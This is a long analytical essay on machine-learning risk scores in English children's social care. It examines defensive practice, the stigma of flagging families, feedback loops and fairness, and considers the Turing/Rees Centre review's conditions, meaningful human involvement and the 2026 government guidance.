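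The change over time is more suggestive. Between 2020 and 2025, annual enquiries rose by nearly 30,000 while conferences fell by more than 5,000. Councils also opened about 36 enquiries for every 100 referrals in 2025, up from 31 in 2020, so the rise doesn't come from more referrals. Staff may have become quicker to suspect harm or to protect themselves from blame.

But there are other explanations. The Department for Education says that some councils now send families to services such as early help before they count as referrals, so the remaining referrals may be more serious. Councils may also be supporting more families without a conference when an enquiry finds problems, in which case the enquiry wasn't needless even though it led to no plan.

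Figures on the wider system give mixed evidence on whether more children are being harmed. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2025* (2025) reports that the rate of children in need barely changed between 2012–13 and 2023–24, from 332 to 333 per 10,000, which makes a large rise in harm look less likely. Over the same period, the rate of children in care rose from 59 to 69 per 10,000, which might mean that more children were in serious danger. However, a growing share of children in care are unaccompanied asylum seekers, who mostly enter care because they have no parent in the country.

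If researchers knew which councils used flags and when they started, they could use national figures to check whether enquiries rose faster in those councils than in similar ones, and whether fewer of the extra enquiries led to conferences. That result would fit defensive practice and anchoring equally well. The Local Government Association's survey doesn't identify the councils that use risk scores, so researchers can't make this comparison from published information.

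### Whether a score can protect a worker who closes a case

Supporters of risk scores could reply that a score should make social workers less defensive. At present, if a worker closes a case and a child is hurt, she has only her own account of why the risk seemed low. A score gives her something independent to point to. Even if the family was flagged, she could show that most flagged families don't have the predicted outcome, and that she gave sensible reasons for thinking this family wouldn't either.

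I think a social worker in a well-run council could feel free to close a flagged case she judges to be low-risk, but it depends on how people judge her afterwards. Suppose social workers close 100 flagged cases, estimating a 6% chance of harm in each. If they are right, about six of these children will come to harm. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, those six misses are as bad as 54 needless interventions, while acting on all 100 flags would mean 94. Closing the cases is the better policy, even though some children will come to harm. But an inquiry will examine one of those six cases, with the flag at the top of the file, and not the 94 that were rightly closed.

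Managers would have to collect the missing evidence themselves. They could review a random sample of closed flagged cases every few months, including those where nothing went wrong, and record how the workers had reasoned. When a case did end badly, the council could then show what it had approved in similar cases and how they had turned out. It would also have to put in writing beforehand that closing a flagged case for good reasons is acceptable, because a promise made after a child has died comes too late to influence anyone's decision.

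A council also makes the defensive choice easier if it requires workers to justify overriding a flag but lets them follow one with a single click. Asking for the same two or three sentences either way would remove that difference. A manager's countersignature could help by moving some of the responsibility from the worker to the organisation, but it could also mean that two people who fear blame have to agree before anyone closes a case.

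The same rules would have to apply to low scores. A worker who closes a case because of a low score, without looking into Mia's bruise, shouldn't be able to use the score as a defence. Otherwise, instead of acting on high scores to avoid blame, workers would close cases with low scores for the same reason.

Managers could also ask staff openly about fear. In Community Care, Claudia Megele, a psychotherapist who also teaches social work, proposed "fear audits", in which practitioners and their organisations examine how fear affects their decisions. The audits might reveal the unspoken office habits that students described to Whittaker and Havard. But staff would be unwise to answer candidly if their council disciplines people for honest mistakes.

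Directors of children's services also have reason to be defensive, because Ofsted inspects their departments. Protection for workers who close flagged cases would hold only if inspectors judged those decisions by what the worker knew at the time, and criticised needless enquiries as well as missed harm. Inspectors would also need to look at flagged cases that staff rightly closed. If they only asked why someone hadn't acted on a flag, managers would soon tell staff to act on every flag.

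Ofsted's chief inspector said in *Martyn Oliver's speech at the National Children and Adult Services conference* that Ofsted had consulted on a five-point scale with new grades for council inspections, partly to reduce the pressure on leaders. He said the change would let Ofsted set out much more precisely what inspectors look for. That guidance would be a natural place to explain how inspectors will treat a flag that a social worker considered and rejected.

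A council could instead hide the score after screening, as Allegheny does, so that investigators and later caseworkers don't have to justify going against a flag. Allegheny's screening supervisors still do, because the county keeps a record of the score at the time of each decision.

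## The stigma of being flagged

Hiding the score after screening would also limit how many people see Kelly as a high-risk mother. A stigma is a label that makes others think less of a person and treat them worse. A police officer who reads "high risk" on the file may be short with her, and a head teacher who hears about it may treat Jordan's next playground fight as a sign of trouble at home. The label can harm them even if nobody makes a formal decision about the family.

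### Stigma, error, discrimination and privacy

Leslie and colleagues list stigma among the harms of false positives, but correctly flagged families can suffer it too. A family whose flag proves right may meet contempt from every professional who reads it. A wrongly flagged family may escape stigma if the social worker finds no cause for concern and treats them as she would anyone else. A more accurate model would therefore stigmatise fewer families by mistake, but it would not help those it flags correctly.

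Discrimination means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. If staff were equally cold to every flagged family, they would stigmatise them all without discriminating by race or income. A model can also discriminate without lowering anyone's opinion of a family. For example, migrant children may miss out on help if a model gives them low scores because it has few records about them. Stigma and discrimination often go together, though, because a model that flags poor families more often also exposes them to more stigma.

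Kelly loses some privacy when a social worker learns about her rent arrears, even if the social worker thinks no worse of her. A bare score of 17 reveals no specific fact about her life, but people who see it may still think less of her. *Red flags!*, a study of British parents' views on how family services use data, reports that Xantura claimed it could identify problems such as anger issues, dangerous dogs and a history of promiscuous or unsafe sex. The study takes this from a project briefing cited by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, so the claim is third-hand. If a council did label families with such problems, the labels would be more intrusive and more insulting than a number.

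### From a flag to a higher score

A flag can also lead to a higher score later. Suppose Kelly and her neighbour Donna have the same difficulties, but only Kelly's have reached the council's records, so only Kelly has a flag. Her social worker expects trouble and visits more often. On each visit to either family, there is a 20% chance that the worker sees something she feels she should record, such as an empty fridge.

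| | Kelly | Donna |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in a year | 6 | 2 |
| Chance of a recorded concern on each visit | 20% | 20% |
| Average number of concerns recorded | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one recorded concern | 74% | 36% |

If each recorded concern multiplies the model's odds by 1.5, one concern raises a 10% prediction to about 14%, and two raise it to 20%. Kelly's score will probably rise faster than Donna's, even though the two women live the same way. The next worker sees the higher score and has more reason to expect trouble.

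The worker's expectations could make this worse by changing what she records on each visit. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports that Americans affected by child welfare services or working in them worried about models that focus on a family's deficits and ignore its strengths. They feared such a model could give workers too negative a view of a family and lead them to act on it.

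The loop can also start when a family accepts help. Leslie and colleagues describe a model that uses families' past contact with public services to decide which of them need preventive support. Accepting support increases a family's contact with services, which the model treats as a sign of greater need, so it recommends more support. If the council later trains a new model on these records, that model may learn the same pattern.

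Allegheny's model predicts removal, which only partly solves this problem. Hotline staff can't make that prediction come true just by following the score, but extra concerns about Kelly could still be fed into such a model as facts about her past.

Closer watching isn't always unfair. If Mia is in danger, the extra visits may be how the council finds out. Visits can also produce good news, but it will lower the score only if workers record it and the model uses it. One English council told the review's roundtable that its social workers had asked for a tool to show families' strengths as well as their risks. Developers could count concerns per visit instead of in total, which would give Kelly and Donna the same rate of 20%. But with only two visits to Donna, her recorded rate would depend heavily on luck.

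In the last step, the family withdraws. Kelly notices that the social worker's questions have become more suspicious, so she stops ringing the council and misses an appointment. The worker records that she is "not engaging". The flag has helped to produce behaviour that seems to confirm it. But some parents avoid social workers because they are hiding harm, and a worker who can't see the family can't easily tell the difference.

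Some evidence supports the early steps. In the Los Angeles pilot, flagged investigations involved more staff contacts, as the county intended. But no study here follows flagged families through the whole sequence, and the American trials offer mild evidence against a strong loop, since access to a score didn't clearly increase later reports in either Colorado or Northampton County. These results are averages over all families, so they could hide a rise among those with high scores. A trial could check for this by taking families with the same score and comparing how many concerns workers record per visit when they can and can't see the score.

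### Four hard cases

Suppose Kelly's flag was right, and a court removes Mia within the year. The council did nothing wrong by looking more closely at a child in danger, and the label was a reasonable forecast. But protecting Mia didn't require a receptionist to be rude to Kelly, or a GP to doubt what she said about her back pain. If Kelly was wronged, it was by treatment like this, or by a label that outlasts the danger. In English law, many criminal convictions become "spent" after a set time, and people usually no longer have to declare them. A council could similarly give its flags an expiry date.

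The wrong is harder to identify when nobody tells Kelly about her flag. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished people whose discrediting attribute others already know about from people who can still hide it. Kelly fits neither group, because the professionals know about her label and she doesn't. She can't feel ashamed of the flag or avoid the council because of it, but staff can still treat her worse, and she has no chance to tell them that the police call-out was to the flat next door. The main wrong is the secrecy, which is more serious if staff act on the mistake.

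Many British parents could be in this position. In *Data linkage for early intervention in the UK* (2021), Edwards, Gillies and Gorin describe how Liverpool City Council combined 35 data feeds from schools, health services, the benefits system and elsewhere to find families for early intervention. Parents have no easily accessible register that shows what happens to their data. Telling Kelly about a flag is also risky, since it could shame her or warn a violent partner that the council is watching. Those risks may justify telling her carefully, or sometimes waiting, but they don't justify keeping every flag secret.

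A flag that leads only to an offer of early help may wrong no one. If Kelly gets a call offering advice on her arrears, and nothing happens if she says no, she may well be glad of it. But if someone records that she "declined support", and this counts against her with the next worker or in the next version of the model, the offer was less voluntary than it sounded, and she is wronged by being penalized for refusing. It would also be wrong to hide the reason for the call by telling her that the council was ringing everyone. A council can avoid both wrongs by being honest about why it rang and keeping refusals out of the score.

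The label itself is most clearly at fault when it rests partly on a parent's own childhood in care. American research cited by Leslie and colleagues found that a parent's time in foster care helps predict abuse or neglect of her children. Take Leanne, who spent four years in care. She didn't choose to go there, and the state that was responsible for looking after her now counts that history against her as a mother. Leslie and colleagues warn that relying on such facts without reflection can reinforce a family's stigma and disregard the parent's agency.

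Using Leanne's care history in the model discredits her, because it presents her as damaged by something that others did. That she didn't choose her past can't be enough of an objection, because a baby doesn't choose her age either, and few people would mind a model using that, which discredits no one. A supporter of the model could reply that the information might help Leanne, because a worker who knows about it may realise that she has little family support. That is a good reason for the worker to ask her about her childhood, but a weak reason to include it in a score that doesn't show what went into it.

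The statistic may also be out of date. If care has improved since the model's developers collected their data, the model will overstate the risk for parents who left care recently. Developers could run the model with and without the information that a parent was in care and see how many flags change. If few do, leaving it out makes little difference, but if many do, the council has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies counting parents' time in care against them.

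### What affected people have said

The 10 family members in Leslie and colleagues' workshop met in December 2019, with help from the charity Family Rights Group. The review reports no remarks from them about stigma, but several of their concerns are relevant to it. They raised the problem of disputed information in their records. People at the workshop and the professionals' roundtable also pointed out that children's services have too little data on "the rich". The family members doubted that the social care system, with its existing culture, skills and resources, was ready to use machine learning well. They wanted national standards, and they stressed the importance of consent and of giving families a say at every stage.

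Family members also said they had felt pressure to give services positive feedback so that they would receive other services in future. Satisfaction surveys may therefore miss stigma, because a mother who feels that staff look down on her may still tick "very satisfied". The group was small and the review does not say how many people held each view, so these views are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

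Brown and colleagues' workshops in the United States involved 83 people, including families, child welfare staff and service providers. General distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithms, according to Toi Āria, a New Zealand research centre that took part. The researchers suggested greater transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable. Three of the five researchers had helped develop the Allegheny model, so they had an interest in making such tools acceptable. A parent could also feel comfortable with a tool that leads staff to treat her badly, especially if she never finds out that it has this effect.

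Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven workshops in the United States with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. They asked the more basic question of whether agencies should use these models at all. Most participants opposed the current models because they thought the models made existing problems worse, and the researchers describe their findings as more critical than those of Brown and colleagues. The difference may partly reflect the question, the choice of participants, or the researchers' own sympathies, since they wanted to show how others could work in solidarity with affected communities and possibly oppose the agencies.

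Participants also suggested using data to evaluate child welfare agencies and their staff. Another idea was a tool that would tell mandated reporters, such as teachers, who must report suspected abuse by law, when not to make a report. This would address stigma earlier than a screening score can, because families who aren't reported don't get a label. But it could be dangerous if it discouraged a teacher from reporting real abuse. Some participants preferred alternatives with little or no technology.

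The British research has a much larger sample. Edwards and colleagues drew on a survey of 843 parents, designed to represent parents across the UK, to study "social licence", meaning public acceptance of a practice beyond legal permission for it. *Red flags!* reports these results from the survey:

| Parents' view or knowledge | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Parents don't know or understand how agencies use their information | 82% |
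| Governments should publicise that they join up families' records and explain why | 81% |
| Knew that agencies can join records from different sources | 53% |
| Joining records without consent is acceptable | 14% |

Parents with higher incomes, higher qualifications and higher-level occupations were more accepting of data linkage than Black parents, lone parents, younger parents and parents in larger households. Edwards and colleagues say that these less accepting groups, taken together, are more likely to be the targets of early intervention. A council that relied on overall approval would therefore be relying partly on the approval of parents it is unlikely to flag. In later work, *The moral, the political and social licence in digitally-driven family policy* (2023), Edwards, Gillies and colleagues criticise the use of social licence to justify linking families' data and using it to make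 predictions.

The survey asked about joining records, which is a broader practice than flagging. A parent could object to it on privacy grounds without fearing stigma. The project's nine focus groups are also limited, because most of the 36 parents had contact only with the family services that everyone uses. Researchers also interviewed 23 parents who had used or been subject to family support or intervention, from parenting classes to the removal of their children. These parents are closer to Kelly's position, but they answered advertisements for the research, and those with bad experiences may have been keener to take part.

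### Whether a score could spare families an investigation

Supporters of risk scores can reply that an ordinary referral already stigmatises families, and that a score might spare some of them worse stigma. Kelly's neighbours can see a social worker at her door three times in a fortnight, but not a flag on the council's computer. If a low score helps a screener to close a minor report, the family may avoid those visits.

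In a talk, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (2020), Chouldechova cited an estimate that 37.4% of American children experience a child protection investigation by age 18. Section 47 enquiries are common in England too, so even a modest reduction in needless ones could spare many families an unpleasant experience.

The American trials give this reply some support. The teams Haim and Vaithianathan studied investigated slightly fewer low-risk families when they had a score, at least for a while. In Colorado, the score seems to have changed which families teams investigated, so it probably spared some families an investigation and led to one for others.

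The reply is much weaker for a model like those in the English pilot, because a model can spare many safe families an investigation only if it is good at identifying them. With error rates like the pilot's, the absence of a flag barely lowers the estimated risk, so it gives a screener little reason to close a case they would otherwise have investigated.

The argument that a flag replaces a worse label with a milder one also fails when a council searches its records for families to approach. Nobody has referred these families, so the flag may be the first sign to anyone that something is wrong. Some will still be glad of the help that follows.

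### Whether flags deter families from seeking help

A former social worker told a roundtable held by Leslie and colleagues that needless investigations, or cases kept open too long because of a high score, could badly damage a family's relationship with its social worker. The review adds that they may make families less willing to ask for help. This is a plausible concern from a practitioner, not a measurement of what families do.

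*Red flags!* reports that bad experiences of data-led practice made parents mistrustful and led them to avoid services they thought likely to link and profile their data. This is the most direct British evidence of parents withdrawing from services, and councils should take it seriously. But it concerns data linkage as a whole, not only risk scores, and the interviewees were too few to show how common avoidance is. A mother might stop confiding in her health visitor because she thinks the notes will reach children's services, even if her council has never used risk scores.

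Believing that the council may be scoring them can also deter families, even if they have no flag or their council doesn't use flags. Secrecy might therefore keep some families from withdrawing for a while, but parents who discovered a hidden system could lose more trust than if the council had told them at the start. Edwards and colleagues argue that public campaigns about the merits of data linkage could also reassure better-off parents while driving disadvantaged ones further away. They recommend a dialogue in which parents help to decide its limits, which would at least give a council the chance to change its plans.

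No study here separates the effect of flags from that of shared records or the ordinary fear of social workers. An experiment could begin to do so by telling one group of parents that a council shares records between services, telling a second that it also uses them to score families, and telling a third neither. Researchers would then ask all the parents whether they would ring the council for help with debt or a violent partner. The difference between the first two groups would show how much scoring adds to any reluctance, although parents may not do in a crisis what they say they would. A council that introduced flags openly could also count how many parents ring for help themselves before and after the announcement, and compare the change with that in a similar council without flags.

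## The conditions the Turing and Rees Centre review set for using scores

How parents react to being scored probably depends partly on the rules their council follows. In their 2020 ethics review, Leslie and colleagues proposed such rules, organised around three questions: "Should we be doing this?", "Can we do this right?" and "What is to be done?"

The review's first question was whether anyone should be using machine learning in children's services at all. The answer could be no even for a well-built model, for example if a council bought it to replace social workers it could no longer afford. The second question was what good design and practice would require if the use of machine learning could be justified. The third led to eight recommendations.

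### Whether councils should use scores at all

Leslie and colleagues compared eight ethical codes and standards for social workers with eleven statements on the ethics of AI, and drew out four values that the two fields share:

- **Respect** the dignity of each person and the life she wants to lead.
- **Connect** with people openly and sincerely, and work with them.
- **Care** for everyone's wellbeing.
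- **Protect** social justice and the public interest, which includes challenging discrimination.

In Kelly's case, respect would mean hearing her side of the story, connecting would mean telling her honestly why the council had rung, and care would mean making sure that a flag led to something useful for her children. To protect social justice, the council would have to ask why its records cover so many mothers like Kelly and so few wealthy ones.

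Hardly anyone would reject these values, but they can conflict. Caring for Mia may mean investigating when Kelly wants to be left alone. Leslie and colleagues call the safety of an endangered child "an inviolable priority". That resolves the conflict when someone knows that a child is in danger, but councils want scores for the cases where nobody knows whether the child is in danger.

The reviewers then considered three facts about English children's services that might make scores unjustified even if the technology worked. One was austerity. In 2016–17, 89% of directors of children's services said they were finding it increasingly hard to meet their legal duties to children in need with the money they had. People at the review's roundtable worried that councils wanted predictive models mainly to save money. Leslie and colleagues concluded that systems which in practice devalue human-centred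 social care are "not ethically permissible". Some uses of scores could still be permissible in a council that is short of money. For example, a manager could use a flag to decide which family her one free social worker should visit first. But closing low-scoring referrals without reading them would replace the care that the score was meant to support.

The reviewers also raised the possibility that councils might not be ready. They drew on an earlier list of barriers to innovation in children's services, which included poor data, staff without enough time or skills, and management that rewarded compliance. They judged that these conditions made it difficult to use scores about individuals responsibly, and that councils which went ahead too soon could harm families. They said a thorough answer on readiness would need research nobody had done. The 2026 survey suggests that statistical skills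 are still scarce.

### Poverty and the outcomes predicted

The reviewers' last reason for doubt was the link between poverty and the outcomes that models predict. Poor families have much more contact with children's services than other families, so signs of poverty help to predict outcomes such as removal. A model that uses this pattern is more accurate but gives poor families higher scores. Leslie and colleagues therefore argue that an effective model has to reproduce existing inequality.

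Risk scores can burden poor families even when a model works equally well for everyone. Suppose the outcome the model predicts occurs in 8% of poorer families and 2% of others, and the model has 50% recall and 40% precision in both groups.

| | Poorer families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Families scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outcome follows | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged | 100 | 25 |
| Flagged, and the outcome follows | 40 | 10 |
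| False positives | 60 | 15 |
| Chance of a flag if the outcome doesn't follow | 6.5% | 1.5% |

Among families who don't go on to have the outcome, poorer ones are more than four times as likely to be flagged. Developers could equalise that chance, but precision or recall would then differ between the groups. Leslie and colleagues list six formal definitions of fairness, warn that some are incompatible, and say developers should choose between them with the people affected. This is reasonable, because no calculation can show whether it is worse to flag poor families wrongly more often or to give them less reliable flags.

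The reviewers also say that deprivation doesn't by itself cause abuse or neglect, so nobody should use a score based on it to explain what is happening in a particular home. The warning is sound, but money does seem to matter. In a randomised experiment in Wisconsin, Maria Cancian and colleagues (2013) found that mothers who could keep all the child support paid for their children were about 10% less likely to have a maltreatment report accepted for investigation than mothers who could keep only part. If poverty contributes to harm, a flag based on Kelly's arrears is a reason to help her with them, but a poor reason to suspect her of hurting Mia.

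Leslie and colleagues suggest that when unjust social conditions predict the outcome, data scientists may do better to study the causes of those conditions, or to model what helps families. Peter Buzzi, a safeguarding researcher, gives an example from Essex, where the council used machine learning to estimate how many children in each community might not be ready for school by their fifth birthday, and shared the anonymised totals with parents and services. This approach doesn't label individuals, but the totals can't help a screening worker decide how to respond to the call from Jordan's teacher.

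### Keeping the judgment with the social worker

Leslie and colleagues say councils can justify using a scoring system only if its data, design, testing and training are all good enough. Four of their conditions directly concern the social worker's judgment.

**Interpretable models.** A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns facts about a family into a score. The reviewers favour methods such as logistic regression with a fairly small number of factors. They criticise researchers for rebuilding the Allegheny model with methods that combine many decision trees, which made it harder to understand, without substantial justification. Separate software can estimate which facts influenced an opaque model's score, but the reviewers consider its explanations too unreliable.

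Interpretability should help most with anchoring. If Kelly's worker can see that the flag rests on the arrears and the police call-out, she can avoid counting them twice. A new worker might also learn from the reasons, which could reduce deskilling. But in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see inside a simple model while estimating flat prices understood it better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Social workers might do better with families than laypeople did with flats, but a council shouldn't assume that an explanation will help them catch errors.

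The interface should bring information together, show how uncertain the score is, and leave the choice of action to the worker. This is meant to reduce automation bias and anchoring. It might also reduce defensive practice a little, because a worker who closes the case hasn't gone against a recommendation, although she would still have to explain the score on file.

Some of the evidence the reviewers cite comes from aviation. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that described the icing, some had one that gave instructions, and some had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display, and worst of all with the display that gave instructions. This is decent evidence for the principle, but a pilot soon discovers icing, while a social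 worker may never learn that a score was wrong. Allegheny's default decisions are the kind of design the reviewers advise against.

A display of uncertainty also has to make clear what is uncertain. Suppose a council has followed up 50 flagged families and the outcome occurred in 20. The best estimate for the next flagged family is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. A worker who saw only "40%" might treat it as exact, while one who saw "26% to 54%" might think the range described Kelly. The range describes how precisely the council knows the outcome rate among the families its model flags.

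Leslie and colleagues want workers to be trained in what the model predicts, how often it goes wrong, and why a correlation may not reveal a cause, and to practise on cases where the model fails. They present this training partly as protection against deskilling, but learning to interpret a score isn't the same as learning to forecast without one. A worker who understands the model well could still lose the habit of forming her own view.

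The evidence is better for automation bias. In an experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly. Because seeing a model's mistakes can also cause algorithm aversion, trainers would need to show workers its successes too, in realistic proportions. The Colorado teams received training, but the trial didn't compare them with untrained teams, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

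The reviewers say workers should be accountable for how they respond to the software and for their overall performance, so that they have a reason to check the software. They cite work on simulated flights by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), in which participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Careful people may simply feel more accountable, so the finding doesn't prove that imposing accountability would have the same effect.

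In children's services, accountability could also increase defensive practice, unless managers question needless enquiries as closely as missed harm.

None of these four conditions does much to reduce stigma, because a label can harm Kelly even if her social worker understands it perfectly. The review's more relevant requirements are that developers be careful with inputs such as a parent's time in care, that families can get an explanation of a score, and that they have a say in whether and how a council uses one.

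### Whether a score can be only an aid

Leslie and colleagues want staff to treat scores as "important but subsidiary aids" to their judgment. One could object that a score cannot be both important and subsidiary. If it never changes a decision, the council has wasted its money. If it does, it has replaced part of the staff's judgment in those cases, even if the council calls it an aid.

The best reply is that a flag can change a social worker's decision without making it, just as a health visitor's letter can. Suppose a flag prompts Kelly's worker to reread the file. She notices that Jordan misses school mostly after weekends when the boyfriend stays, asks Kelly about it, and learns that he has hit her. Without the flag she might have closed the case, but she keeps it open because of facts that she found and can defend.

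This reply doesn't cover every case. When Kelly's worker raised her estimate from 2% to 11% on seeing the flag, she learned no new fact about the family but relied on the model for part of her forecast. That can be sensible if she knows how reliable the model is, and she still has to interpret the family's situation and decide what an 11% chance justifies. The reviewers' claim therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that a score can replace some of a worker's forecasting and still be an aid, provided that it doesn't also determine the response.

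The comparison with a health visitor is imperfect, because a social worker can ring the health visitor and ask what he meant but can't question an opaque score. She has to accept the score, ignore it or guess what it was based on. This is a stronger argument for interpretable models than the claim that they help people spot mistakes.

When workers record a judgment before seeing the score, a council could check whether the score is secondary to that judgment by reviewing the cases where they changed their minds. The score would be working as an aid if workers could usually point to something they had gone back and checked, but if they could usually cite only the score, the council would be delegating more of the decision to the score than it admits.

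### Meaningful human involvement

A human is meaningfully involved in a decision if she considers the case herself and has the knowledge, time and authority to decide differently from the software. A manager who reads the referral about Jordan, sees the flag and rings the school is meaningfully involved. If a manager confirms 50 preset decisions in an hour, she has 72 seconds for each and almost certainly isn't meaningfully involved.

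The phrase now appears in UK data protection law. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

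The law doesn't specify what "meaningful" involvement requires. In guidance on AI written before the 2025 Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said that reviewers should take an active part, weigh the system's recommendation against other information rather than routinely apply it, and have the authority and competence to reject it. This is close to what Leslie and colleagues wanted, but the purpose of the legal test is to determine whether the special safeguards for automated decisions apply. A worker could be meaningfully involved and still be anchored by the score, badly trained or afraid of blame.

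It can also be unclear who has made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. UK courts don't have to follow that ruling. If they followed it, and a council's managers nearly always acted on flags, the flag might count as the decision even if a manager's name was on the form.

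### Too permissive or too demanding

Leslie and colleagues call their findings preliminary and in need of further consultation. They are deliberately "agnostic" about whether councils could achieve the good practice they discuss, and they say that people must judge uses of machine learning case by case. They describe the role that predictive models should play in protecting children as "less than clear". Because the review contains both conditions for using scores and doubts about them, councils that want to use scores and campaigners who want to ban them could both quote it.

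Community Care reported two responses when the review came out. David Leslie said the review aimed to set the bar for best practice, and that the work still needed to reach it shouldn't stop data science from improving social care. Claudia Megele, who then chaired a national network of principal children and families social workers, said the time wasn't right. She argued that models would build the effects of austerity into practice, and that most councils' data were known to be unsuitable.

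Buzzi, who worked with the same network, supported national standards but doubted that good intentions would survive tight budgets. He also questioned the assurance that professionals still make the decisions, because people who take data to be objective may stop thinking critically, which he called "decisional blindness". For critics like these, a list of conditions may do harm by making scores look acceptable before anyone has met the conditions. Many participants in Stapleton and colleagues' American workshops went further and opposed the current models altogether.

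The review's conditions can also seem too demanding. The researchers who rebuilt Allegheny's model suggested that understanding how a system works has limited value if the system only finds correlations. If an opaque model ranks families better, a rule against it could leave some children unprotected. Ordinary practice wouldn't meet the review's standards either, because social workers can't always explain their hunches and few councils know how often their staff are wrong. The fair comparison is between a council with scores and the same council without them. If the Colorado trial's results on injuries are right, waiting until every condition is met could leave some children less safe. But the English pilot's models performed so poorly that an English council would lose much less by waiting.

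### What became of the call for national standards

Leslie and colleagues made eight recommendations:

1. Make responsible design and use of machine learning mandatory through national standards.
2. Connect practitioners and data scientists in different councils so that they can learn from each other.
3. Build in the consent and participation of affected people when councils design, buy and introduce models.
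4. Fund research on whether organisations and staff are ready.
5. Find out how councils use data and how well it works.
6. Use data to study and address the root causes of families' need for services.
7. Model families' strengths and good outcomes, with communities helping to set the aims.
8. Improve data and people's understanding of it through professional training.

The family members at the review's workshop had asked for the mandatory standards. Nearly seven years later, England has national guidance on AI in social care, but it is non-statutory and voluntary. The Department for Education published this guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November. Ministers could go a little further under the 2025 Act, which lets them make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

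According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. It lists uses including transcribing and summarising notes, translating, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. The article does not mention risk scores. The main evidence is a 63% cut in administrative time in a Swindon adult social care pilot, which does not show whether a score improves decisions about children. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), also emphasises paperwork.

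Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. That fits the review's view that a social worker shouldn't have to manage the risks alone, but it leaves a lot to individual councils. As of June 2026, the department had posted no response on the page for its spring call for evidence.

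There has been more progress on connecting practitioners and on training. Between June and October 2026, hundreds of social workers, managers, commissioners and data staff took part in communities of practice commissioned by the Department for Education. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports a strong consensus that professional judgment must remain central, and describes having a "human in the loop" as "a red line". Participants also wanted to rethink quality assurance because AI is now part of the process. That is a useful addition, since a person in the loop can approve an AI's output without checking it.

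Social Finance has also produced an AI training framework with learning objectives for five sessions, linked to social work's professional capabilities framework. The discussions covered recording, transcription, AI agents for particular tasks, and the limits of AI in supporting decisions. Social workers who have learned to correct AI-drafted assessments would still need separate training to interpret a score of 17.

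Suppliers and lawyers have both asked the government for clearer rules. techUK told the department that the barriers to wider use were structural, cultural and regulatory, and asked for practical guidance on acceptable use so that councils could introduce AI safely and at scale. Bath (2026), a family law barrister, urges a pause in *Predictive AI in children's social care* before councils go further with predictive tools. She wants legislators to introduce stronger legal and procedural safeguards and better evaluation, and warns of "significant and often irreversible damage", particularly to marginalised groups. Voluntary guidance could give suppliers much of the clarity they want, but Kelly's lawyer couldn't enforce it.
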